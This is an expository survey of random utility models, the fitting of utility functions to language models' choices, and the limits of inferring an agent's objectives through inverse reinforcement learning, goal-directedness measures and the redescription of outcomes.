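| An entropy term that rewards the person's own choices | P does not become more popular | Declines | Declines |

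Shifting tastes and an entropy term predict the same behaviour here. The test described earlier, with two options of known and equal value, would distinguish them, because only the agent with an entropy term would pay to choose for itself.

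## Whether one utility function fits the choices of language models

Researchers can offer a language model the same two options thousands of times, starting a new conversation each time so that the model always begins from the same state. They can then estimate its choice probabilities precisely and test whether a single utility function explains them. This is harder with people, who may remember their earlier answers when a question is repeated, so a change of answer is hard to interpret.

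### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and draws one at random by the logit rule, with the scores as utilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this is equivalent to adding Gumbel errors to the scores. A setting called temperature, equal to 1/β, controls the size of the errors. Suppose a model must answer "A" for tea or "B" for coffee, and the score for "A" is 0.85 higher. The model picks tea 70 percent of the time at temperature 1, 85 percent of the time at 0.5, and almost always when the temperature is close to zero.

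A language model that answers with a single token therefore fits a random utility model on any one question. But we learn little about its preferences from this, because it assigns the scores to the labels "A" and "B" in one *prompt*, the text that the model receives. If listing coffee first changes how strongly the model favours tea, the scores depend on more than the value of the drinks. A utility function for the drinks would have to explain the model's choices across many prompts.

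Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments, each described by its expected return and its risk. The models almost always rejected an investment that was worse in both respects, and they ranked the others consistently. But moving an investment within the list could change its score. Adding a third, clearly worse investment could also change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The logit rule guarantees IIA only if the scores stay fixed, and here the new option changed them. These shifts rarely reversed a choice unless the two investments were nearly equal in value.

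### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a utility function covering a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, requiring "A" or "B" as the answer. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program selected the most informative ones, mainly those whose two outcomes seemed close in utility. The researchers presented each selected pair in both orders, usually ten times each.

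They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model, in which each outcome has an average utility μ and an independent, bell-shaped error with its own variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model chooses x 76 percent of the time.

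The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of randomly selected sets of three outcomes, and the value a model placed on a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict a large model's choices from its internal activity almost as well as from the fitted utilities, which is some evidence for the realist reading. They concluded that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, including some that their developers presumably did not intend. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten lives in the United States.

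Some answers depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o compared $3,000 with a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as expressing indifference and count it as a 50/50 split, which makes the fitted utilities more accurate. But a model with a fixed bias towards "A" would also pick "A" in both orders whenever the bias outweighed the difference in utility, even if it slightly preferred the car. Averaging over both orders removes the bias but can hide weak preferences.

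### Evidence for a single utility function in newer models

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used the same method on seven newer models. They fitted a separate utility function for each model in each of four domains. Three concerned saving lives, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, ranging from 88.9 to 100 percent. Some of these choices may have been easy to predict, since a model might prefer to save more lives. The average was lowest for policies, but still high at 92.1 percent.

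Newer models also make more consistent choices about risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 units of an invented currency or nothing, and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 units. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 guaranteed units, GPT-5.1 at 9.29, and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The offers were in whole units, so an agent that maximised the expected amount, and took the guaranteed 10 units when the two options tied, would score about 9.5. GPT-5.6 is therefore as close to maximising the expected amount as this test can measure.

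The same models' answers also became less sensitive to the wording and layout of the question. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that both trends occur because newer models calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is asked. Consistent with this, older models came closer to maximising expected value when they could reason before answering or see all the guaranteed amounts together.

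But a model can be stable without maximising expected value. When the prompt said that a low outcome would cause a disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, some models avoided the risk and still did so after the researchers reworded the question. Rewording affected choices more when the prompt didn't explain why a low outcome would be bad. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore think that stability depends on whether a model can settle on one clear rule for the situation, whatever the rule is.

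Stable answers are weaker evidence for a hidden objective if a model calculates expected value in a simple game but follows another rule elsewhere. GPT-5.6 did not avoid risk in the game or in gambles worth about $10, but it valued gambles worth an average of $10 million at roughly 8 percent below that average. A single utility function could explain this if extra money matters less to the model as the amounts grow. Claude Opus 5's choices also depended on who would benefit. It valued the gamble at 9.10 units when playing for itself, 9.48 for another AI and 7.98 for a human. One utility function can fit these choices only if the same prize counts as a different outcome for each recipient.

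Claude Opus 5 was also much more sensitive than the other leading models to how the researchers presented the choice, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. More capable models are therefore not all converging on expected value.

### Evidence for several orderings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found inconsistencies that a single ordering with random errors cannot explain. They tested seven fairly small models that anyone can download, using 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, using four wordings and with the items in both orders.

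Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity by measuring how far each set of three items fell short of it. For example, if A beats B 80 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent, but A beats C only 65 percent, the shortfall is 80 − 65 = 15 percentage points. They also simulated the average shortfall that would arise by chance if each item had one score and choices depended only on the gaps between scores.

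The models' shortfalls were larger than chance would produce in nearly every case, and this held within each combination of wording and order. The typical excess over chance ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

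Chawla and colleagues describe this as evidence against random utility models, but they use that term only for models with independent, identically distributed errors. Other random utility models can violate strong stochastic transitivity, including the one Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because it allows some outcomes to have larger errors than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and error variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. A beats B 84 percent of the time but beats C only 75 percent, even though C is worse on average than B. Mazeika and colleagues' model cannot produce a cycle of majority choices, because the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS's cycle is therefore stronger evidence against the model, provided the cycle wasn't a sampling accident.

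Chawla and colleagues propose an alternative in which a model has several orderings, each with its own scores. For each answer, the model picks an ordering at random, then usually follows the logit rule but sometimes chooses by coin toss. This alternative is itself a random utility model in the broad sense, and it can produce cycles for the same reason that Condorcet's mixture can. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also combines the logit rule with occasional random answers, but it uses a single utility function.

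Chawla and colleagues count the orderings by calculating the entropy of the orderings' weights and raising e to that power. Two equally common orderings count as 2, while a 70/30 split counts as e^0.611, or 1.84. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
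| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

The fit for DeepSeek-R1 on jokes was unreliable. Across all seven models, eight of the 28 combinations of model and task needed only one ordering. The highest counts of orderings are less certain, because the method allowed at most five and was less accurate at recovering five from simulated data.

A model can produce several orderings even if it has only one set of values. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the United States. Two of DeepSeek-R1's orderings, which together account for 41 percent of its choices, put Denver third, while its most common ordering puts it 41st. A model whose only goal was to answer correctly could still produce these orderings if its estimates of Denver's size were inconsistent.

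Using several orderings usually improved predictions for pairs left out of the fitting, especially for half-lives and the car dilemmas. This is good evidence that the inconsistencies have a pattern, but the orderings don't fully explain it. On half-lives, Gemma 3's excess shortfall was 4.1 percentage points, about twice GPT-OSS's, yet the method found one ordering for Gemma and two for GPT-OSS. A single ordering with logit errors and coin tosses always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so Gemma's violations of it must have another source. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from errors correlated across items.

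### Why accurate predictions can coexist with cycles

A single ranking can predict most of an agent's choices even if the agent's preferences contain many cycles. Suppose an agent chooses among ten kinds of drink, each available in three brands. It always prefers any tea to any coffee, any coffee to any juice, and so on. But within each kind, it prefers brand 1 to brand 2, brand 2 to brand 3, and brand 3 to brand 1.

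The 30 drinks form 435 pairs, of which 405 involve different kinds. A single ranking can correctly predict the choice in all 405, and in two of the three pairs within each kind. That makes 425 correct predictions, or 98 percent. Only ten of the 4,060 possible sets of three drinks, about 0.25 percent, form a cycle.

Predicting each pair from the other 434 would give a similar result. The ranking would get all 30 pairs of brands of the same kind wrong, because the agent always chooses the opposite of what we would expect from its other choices. If brand 1 beats brand 2 and brand 2 beats brand 3, for example, we would expect brand 1 to beat brand 3, but the agent chooses brand 3. The ranking would still be right 93 percent of the time, close to the average that Zhou and Ackerman found. The errors aren't random, and asking the agent again wouldn't remove them.

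Accuracy also does not reflect how often a model makes each choice. A utility function that predicts the majority choice counts as correct whether the model makes that choice 51 or 99 percent of the time, but strong stochastic transitivity depends on that percentage.

So the two sets of results don't conflict. One utility function summarises most of these models' choices well, but the remaining choices aren't necessarily noise. The studies also tested different models on different questions, and Chawla and colleagues did not test the largest models.

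### Inconsistent prices

A utility function that ranks options correctly may still fail to fit a model's numerical judgements. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a customer wanted. They asked the models for the most the customer would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel, and how much the price of one offer would have to change for the customer to find it just as good as another.

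The two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose a customer would pay up to $400 for flight X, which costs $300, and up to $500 for flight Y, which costs $350. X is worth $100 more than its price and Y is worth $150 more, so the price of Y could rise by $50 before the customer became indifferent between the two flights. If the model's answer is $90 instead, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

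Ford and colleagues asked 300 questions, averaged 15 answers to each and divided the questions into nine groups. Five of the six models failed the test in every group, and the sixth failed in four. Even the best-fitting values were typically wrong by 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels. Answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers in 2 to 12.5 percent of comparisons, depending on the model.

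These errors are too large to be explained by random variation between answers. However, the test assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the customer, so a customer with a fixed budget could fail it without being inconsistent. The models were also estimating another person's preferences, so the results provide little evidence about any objective of their own. Ford and colleagues didn't put the same questions to people, who might do no better.

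### Whether fitted utilities predict behaviour

If a model pursues its fitted utility, that utility should predict more than the model's answers to questions about preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. But naming a favourite painting is similar to choosing between two paintings, so this is a fairly easy test.

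In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on less similar tasks. All five had consistent preferences between entities. Without being told to act on these preferences, they recommended donations in line with them and more often refused requests involving entities they liked less. The effect on the quality of their work was much less clear. On a set of reading questions, two models were more accurate when a preferred entity was involved, by less than one percentage point, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant difference. Slama and colleagues found no effect on complex tasks that the models carried out as agents.

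Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would work harder for an outcome they preferred. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged which of the two pieces was better, without knowing what the sponsor had promised. The researchers also varied the instructions to check that the models could produce better or worse work.

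| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first produced better work |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The first result comes from 8,400 pairs of prompts and is indistinguishable from chance. The appeal for effort improved the models' work even when both versions promised money for a children's hospital, so they weren't already doing their best for a good cause, as they might have been if even a low-ranked outcome were worth full effort. They also took some account of what the sponsor would fund, because harmful causes made their work worse. Training to avoid helping with harmful projects could explain that result without a general tendency to work harder for better outcomes.

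These results suggest that the fitted utility is not a general objective behind everything a model does. It predicts advice and refusals, where the model evaluates the options directly, much better than it predicts effort. A hidden objective might still guide how hard the models work, but there is no sign that it is the same as the utility fitted to their choices between outcomes.

### Comparing stated beliefs with decisions

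The studies of utility provide little evidence on whether a model acts on the beliefs it reports. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this that doesn't require knowing the model's utility function. The test assumes only perturbed utility, which allows for an entropy term and many kinds of random error.

In one conversation, a model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease. In another, it sees the same information and decides whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If the model acts on the probability it stated, two conditions must hold:

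1. *The stated probability must contain everything the model knows that affects its decision.* Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30 percent chance of having the disease but diagnoses only some of them. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model used information that its stated probability left out.
2. *Decisions must follow the probability.* As the stated probability rises, the model must shift towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill.

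Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, but only one, Llama on children with fever, clearly failed the second. Most failures of the first condition were small. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15 percent for Llama and 5 to 6 percent for the others. The stated probabilities are therefore a useful but incomplete guide to the models' decisions.

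A model that fails the first condition may still have an objective, since it might be maximising perturbed utility with beliefs that differ from the ones it reports. Passing both conditions wouldn't prove that a model holds the beliefs it reports, because an agent with different beliefs could make the same choices. The test also requires utility to depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If utility could depend on every detail of a patient's record, any pattern of decisions would count as maximising it.

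## Whether choices can reveal which objective is hidden

Even when a utility function fits an agent's choices, others may fit just as well. The simplest ambiguity is scale. Logit choices reveal only β times the differences in utility, so doubling all the utilities and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Pitis concludes that claims about the "right" value of β are meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the rewards.

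This ambiguity doesn't affect the order of the options, but it prevents comparisons of preference strength between agents. Suppose one drinker chooses tea over coffee 70 percent of the time and another 84 percent of the time. The second might care twice as much about the difference between the drinks, or both might care equally and the second might have twice the β. Observing more of their drink choices won't show which explanation is right.

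If β can be negative, even the order of the utilities is uncertain. An agent with a negative β takes worse options more often, so reversing the sign of β and of every utility also leaves the choices unchanged. Modellers usually require β to be positive, which assumes that agents tend to choose what they like.

### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how much inferring an agent's objective depends on such assumptions. They divide an agent into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's skills and biases. An observer has to infer both parts from the behaviour alone.

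Suppose a drinker always has coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon. Each row below explains this completely.

| Planner | Morning rewards (coffee, tea) | Afternoon rewards (coffee, tea) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the drink with the highest reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Takes the drink with the lowest reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Takes coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon, whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
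| Takes the drink with the highest reward, but is too sleepy in the morning to walk past the coffee machine | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Armstrong and Mindermann's method produces the first three explanations for any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation. The fourth is more like what a friend of the drinker might suggest. A host who wants to please the drinker should serve coffee and then tea if the first explanation is right, tea and then coffee if the second is, anything if the third is, and tea both times if the fourth is.

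Every possible reward function fits the behaviour, because the planner in the third row ignores the rewards. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. They also show that if the observer then acts on the agent's behalf, the loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

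### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function generates the agent's behaviour. A program for the two together therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.
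2. The explanations in the first three rows need only a few more lines than the behaviour itself. In the first row, for example, the reward is 1 for whatever the agent would do and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the highest reward.
3. These three explanations are therefore always among the simplest.

Even if an agent has a real goal that summarises a lot of its behaviour, that goal is at best roughly tied in simplicity with the first row's reward function. Suppose the shortest description of a chess program's moves is that it searches ten moves ahead for a win. The first row's reward function can then give 1 to any move that this search would select, which takes only slightly longer to describe.

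Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so an observer can't use simplicity to distinguish what an agent wants from what it wants to avoid.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any realistic account of a person is more complicated than the first three rows, because it would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This conjecture is less certain than the rest of the argument, but the problem of reversed rewards doesn't depend on it. The whole argument assumes a programming language in which operations such as "take the highest" and "reverse the sign" are short. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is shortest, but they would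 need to know that explanation first.

Observers therefore need assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. People must already share some, since they often agree about what another person wants.

Looking inside the agent may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would first need to know what each part of the program represents.

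### Assuming the wrong planner

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to infer an agent's reward function from its actions. Researchers in this field usually avoid the ambiguity by assuming a particular planner. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens if that assumption is wrong. They consider three common planners:

- An *optimal* planner always takes a best action.
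- A *logit* planner works out the value of each action as if it would act optimally afterwards, then applies the logit rule.
- A *maximum causal entropy* planner maximises reward plus an entropy term at every step.

An inferred reward function is useful if it has the same best plans as the true one. For some purposes, it must also rank all the other plans correctly.

| Assumed planner | When the inferred best plans are right | When the whole ranking is right |
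|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the agent really is optimal | Not guaranteed even then, except in trivial problems |
| Logit | If the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | If the agent follows the logit rule, whatever its β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If the agent has this kind of entropy term, whatever its weight |

An observer who assumes that the agent plans optimally will treat every action as a best one, so a single mistake by the agent leads to a false conclusion. Even an agent that makes no mistakes reveals little. If it always takes the best of three cakes, we learn nothing about how it ranks the other two.

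Wrongly assuming the logit rule leads to less serious errors. Suppose an agent choosing among three cakes takes the best one 60 percent of the time and each of the others 20 percent of the time, although it likes the second cake better than the third. An observer who assumes the logit rule will identify the best cake but wrongly conclude that the other two are equally good.

An observer who confuses the last two planners can recommend the wrong option. In the earlier example with β at 1, a traveller with an entropy term usually chose a bakery with two cakes of utility 1.5 each over one with a single cake of utility 2. An observer who assumes a logit planner will infer that the two cakes have a utility of about 2.19 each, and will recommend the wrong bakery. If the traveller is a logit planner and the observer assumes an entropy term, the observer will infer a utility of about 0.81 for each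 of those cakes, which is too low, but will still recommend the right bakery.

Mistakes about how much the agent cares about the future are more serious. Suppose the agent values a reward one step away at 0.9 times the same reward now, but the observer assumes 0.91. The observer might infer a reward function in which one action brings an extra 910 now and a loss of 1,000 at the next step, whatever the agent then does. Under the observer's assumption these cancel out, because 0.91 × 1,000 = 910, so adding them doesn't change how well the reward function fits the agent's choices. But to the agent they are worth 910 − 900 = 10, which could outweigh every real difference between its options.

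Mistakes about the outcomes of actions cause the same trouble. Adding 1,000 to the reward when a coin lands heads and subtracting 1,000 when it lands tails makes no difference on average if the coin is fair, but adds 20 on average if the probability of heads is 0.51. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three planners is safe against either kind of mistake, however small. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they also find that a very slightly wrong planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

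These results describe the worst case, and an observer who knows something about the reward function may do better. For example, if only one event carries reward, the trick with 910 and 1,000 is impossible. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed choice probabilities can produce large errors in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent between everything. If an agent takes tea 50.1 percent of the time, a small error can reverse its apparent preference, but an observer could reasonably ignore a preference that weak.

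### Modelling known biases

One response is to build people's known biases into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and *hyperbolic discounting*, under which a reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and less over later ones. In one version, the value of a reward d days away is divided by 1 + d. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, since $110 a day away is worth only $55 to them. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and when the thirtieth day arrives, they will switch to the $100.

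Evans and colleagues apply the model to agents looking for somewhere to eat. An agent that sets off for a vegetarian café may pass a donut shop and give in to temptation. In one example, an agent goes to the donut shop on two outings out of three. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the trip to the café as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because its route on one outing suggests it was heading for the café before it gave in.

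A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than a guess, and it depends on how likely the observer thought random errors were beforehand. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a few actions often fit several explanations. An agent that takes a long detour might be avoiding the donut shop, or heading for a noodle shop that it doesn't know is closed.

They also showed 120 people evidence that the agent preferred the café, then asked them to explain similar routes. Participants rated explanations about temptation highest, in line with the model. This supports the model if people are good judges of one another's preferences. The researchers still need normative assumptions, because they have to decide which patterns count as biases. If they left temptation out of the model, its effects would count as a preference or as noise.

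### Changing the setting

Watching an agent in several environments can also help identify its objective. If an agent always takes the best of three cakes, we can remove that cake and see which one it takes instead. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that observing optimal behaviour under every possible set of environmental rules identifies the reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. According to Skalse and Abate, other researchers have shown that combining observations from several environments also reduces the ambiguity for agents with an entropy term.

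Observing an agent in different environments can reveal its rewards only if the observer already knows its planner, meaning how it turns rewards into choices, and the rewards stay the same in each environment. An agent that perfectly maximises a reward function behaves the same in every environment as one that perfectly minimises the negative of that function. If the environments don't vary enough, a reward function that fits the agent's choices in one may lead to bad recommendations in another.

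### Timing the answers

Response times can replace some assumptions about noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) starts from the fact that choice probabilities alone don't reveal a preference if the noise can take any form. In its model, the agent prefers the option with the higher average utility. Suppose tea is better than coffee by 1 unit on 70 days out of 100, and coffee is better than tea by 3 units on the other 30. The drinker chooses tea 70 percent of the time but prefers coffee, which is better by 0.2 units on average.

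We would expect this drinker to choose coffee quickly, because people generally decide faster when the difference between the options is large. Say tea takes three seconds to choose and coffee takes one. Within two seconds, the drinker would have chosen coffee on 30 days and tea on none, so the 70 percent for tea may be misleading. If coffee took longer to choose than tea, we could be confident that the drinker preferred tea.

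In general, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that an agent prefers tea if, for every time limit, it chooses tea within the limit at least as often as it chooses coffee. With p for the probability of choosing tea, and F(t) for the share of choices of each drink made within time t, the condition is

p × F(tea, t) ≥ (1 − p) × F(coffee, t) for every t.

When the condition fails, as it does for the first drinker, the data may not show which option is preferred. But if the noise is symmetric, the condition always holds for the preferred option, so someone who correctly assumes symmetric noise can use this test instead and still identify that option.

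Response times can even reveal preferences between options that the agent has never compared, if the noise is symmetric. If an agent is slow to choose cake Z over X but quick to choose Z over Y, then X is probably closer to Z in value and so better than Y. Comparing average times isn't reliable, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that when the agent chooses Z with probability p, the right measure is the response time within which it makes a share (1 − p)/p of its choices of Z. If it chooses Z over X 80 percent of the time, that share is the fastest quarter.

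The method works only if response times fall as the difference in utility grows. This pattern is well supported for many simple judgements, such as which of two numbers is larger, but impulsive choices may be quick for other reasons. Response times also can't reveal that an agent seeks out what it dislikes. If such an agent decides faster when the difference is larger, its choices and response times will match those of an ordinary agent with the opposite preferences.

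### Measuring goal-directedness

We can ask how well any goal predicts an agent's behaviour, rather than which goal it has. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of this, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. The measure builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does.

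In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. We give the cheese a utility of 1 and its absence a utility of −1, and look for the β at which the logit rule best predicts the mouse's movements. The best value is log 2, or about 0.69, which gives the correct 80/20 split. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this rule gives to the mouse's actual movements, minus the same average for a coin toss:

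(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69. For multi-step decisions, the measure uses policies with an entropy term at every step.

The scale of the utilities doesn't affect the score, because the measure uses the best of all possible values of β. If we double the utilities, the best β halves. If β were fixed at 1, a mouse that always went to the cheese would seem more strongly directed towards cheese worth 2 than towards cheese worth 1.

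The measure allows negative values of β, so a mouse that moves away from the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because they are measuring how unlikely the mouse's success or failure is to be an accident. They suggest that anyone who disagrees could make the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. But the sign would only show whether the mouse tends to get the cheese, and concluding that the mouse wants it would still require a normative assumption.

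If we don't know the agent's goal, we can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. This can make a goal look narrower than it is. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents in a small grid with one to four goal squares, where reaching any of them counted as success. As they added goal squares, success became easier and the score for the true goal fell. The highest score among all the utility functions they tried stayed high, because an optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares and so behaves as if those were its only goals.

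The score also depends on which variables the utility function includes. If we leave out what an agent cares about, its score may be misleadingly low. But if we include the agent's own actions and allow any utility function over them, every agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, including one that follows a fixed list of moves. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure how strongly a language model is directed towards the text it writes.

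## Redescribing outcomes and options

If a utility function may include an agent's own actions, every predictable agent gets the maximum score for goal-directedness. An observer has similar freedom in describing the problem, because they choose how finely to divide the outcomes and the options. Dividing the outcomes more finely can turn a cycle of preferences into a ranking. Dividing the options more finely changes what an agent with an entropy term in its objective will do, even if the agent gains no new abilities.

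### Maurice's reasons

Broome's example of this is a man called Maurice. He chooses staying at home over sightseeing in Rome, because Rome bores him. He chooses Rome over mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because he doesn't want to be a coward. These choices form a cycle, so no utility function over the three activities fits them.

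Staying at home is cowardly only if Maurice turned down mountaineering to do it, so we can split "home" into two outcomes. His ranking, from best to worst, is then:

1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering.

The cycle is gone, and utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent Maurice's choices. Lara Buchak, in a chapter on decision theory for the *Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*, argues that an observer can't simply insist on the shorter list, because how Maurice sees the outcomes is part of what the observer is trying to find out.

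The same method can remove violations of the independence axiom. In the Allais choices, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose that nothing, $2,400 and $2,500 have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.04, but that getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a separate outcome with a utility of −0.5. The first gamble is then worth 0.33 × 1.04 + 0.66 × 1 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.998, slightly less than the certain $2,400, which is worth 1. The separate outcome can't occur in the second choice, where the gambles are worth 0.343 and 0.340, so expected utility fits both choices.

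An attitude to risk can also be built into the outcomes. Buchak's theory of risk lets an agent give a prize less weight than its probability. Suppose an agent values an even chance of a prize with utility 10 at only 2.5. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) points out that a value like this can be read in two ways. Either the prize keeps its utility of 10 and gets a weight of 0.25, or its weight equals its probability of 0.5 and it has a utility of only 5 when it comes from this gamble. On the second reading, the agent maximises expected utility.

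Researchers have long disagreed about whether such redescriptions are legitimate. According to *Localism in decision theory*, most economists and psychologists let an outcome include only a restricted list of features, such as the money the agent receives, and exclude the alternatives that were available. Others let outcomes include anything the agent cares about.

### A utility function for any behaviour

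Splitting outcomes can remove any cycle of preferences, even when the choices make no sense. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor called Herb who wants only the highest return. Herb picks Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat, because his feelings about each share depend on which other share he sees beside it. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive, like Maurice's.

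Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, gives an extreme example of this redescription in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Shah defines utility over whole histories of what an agent has observed and done. At each step, the agent gets 1 for taking the action it would in fact take after that history, and 0 for any other. The agent's actual behaviour scores 1 at every step, so no other behaviour can score higher.

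If a drinker has tea on the first day and then switches drinks every day, "tea, coffee, tea" scores 3 over three days, while "tea, tea, coffee" scores 2 because the second tea breaks the pattern. The same method gives a utility function to a robot that only twitches. Shah concludes that the consistency theorems alone can't show that an advanced machine will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, since a machine without such goals also maximises some utility function.

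The recipe assumes that the observer knows exactly what the agent will do after every history. It doesn't explain a drinker who really chooses at random, because no fixed utility function accounts for a 70/30 split.

Even for predictable agents, a very fine description leaves most of the utility function undetermined. Suppose we split all three of Maurice's activities by what he turned down, which gives six outcomes. His three choices now compare three pairs with no outcome in common. Of the 720 ways to rank six outcomes without ties, 90 fit his choices, whereas exactly one ranking fitted when we split only "home".

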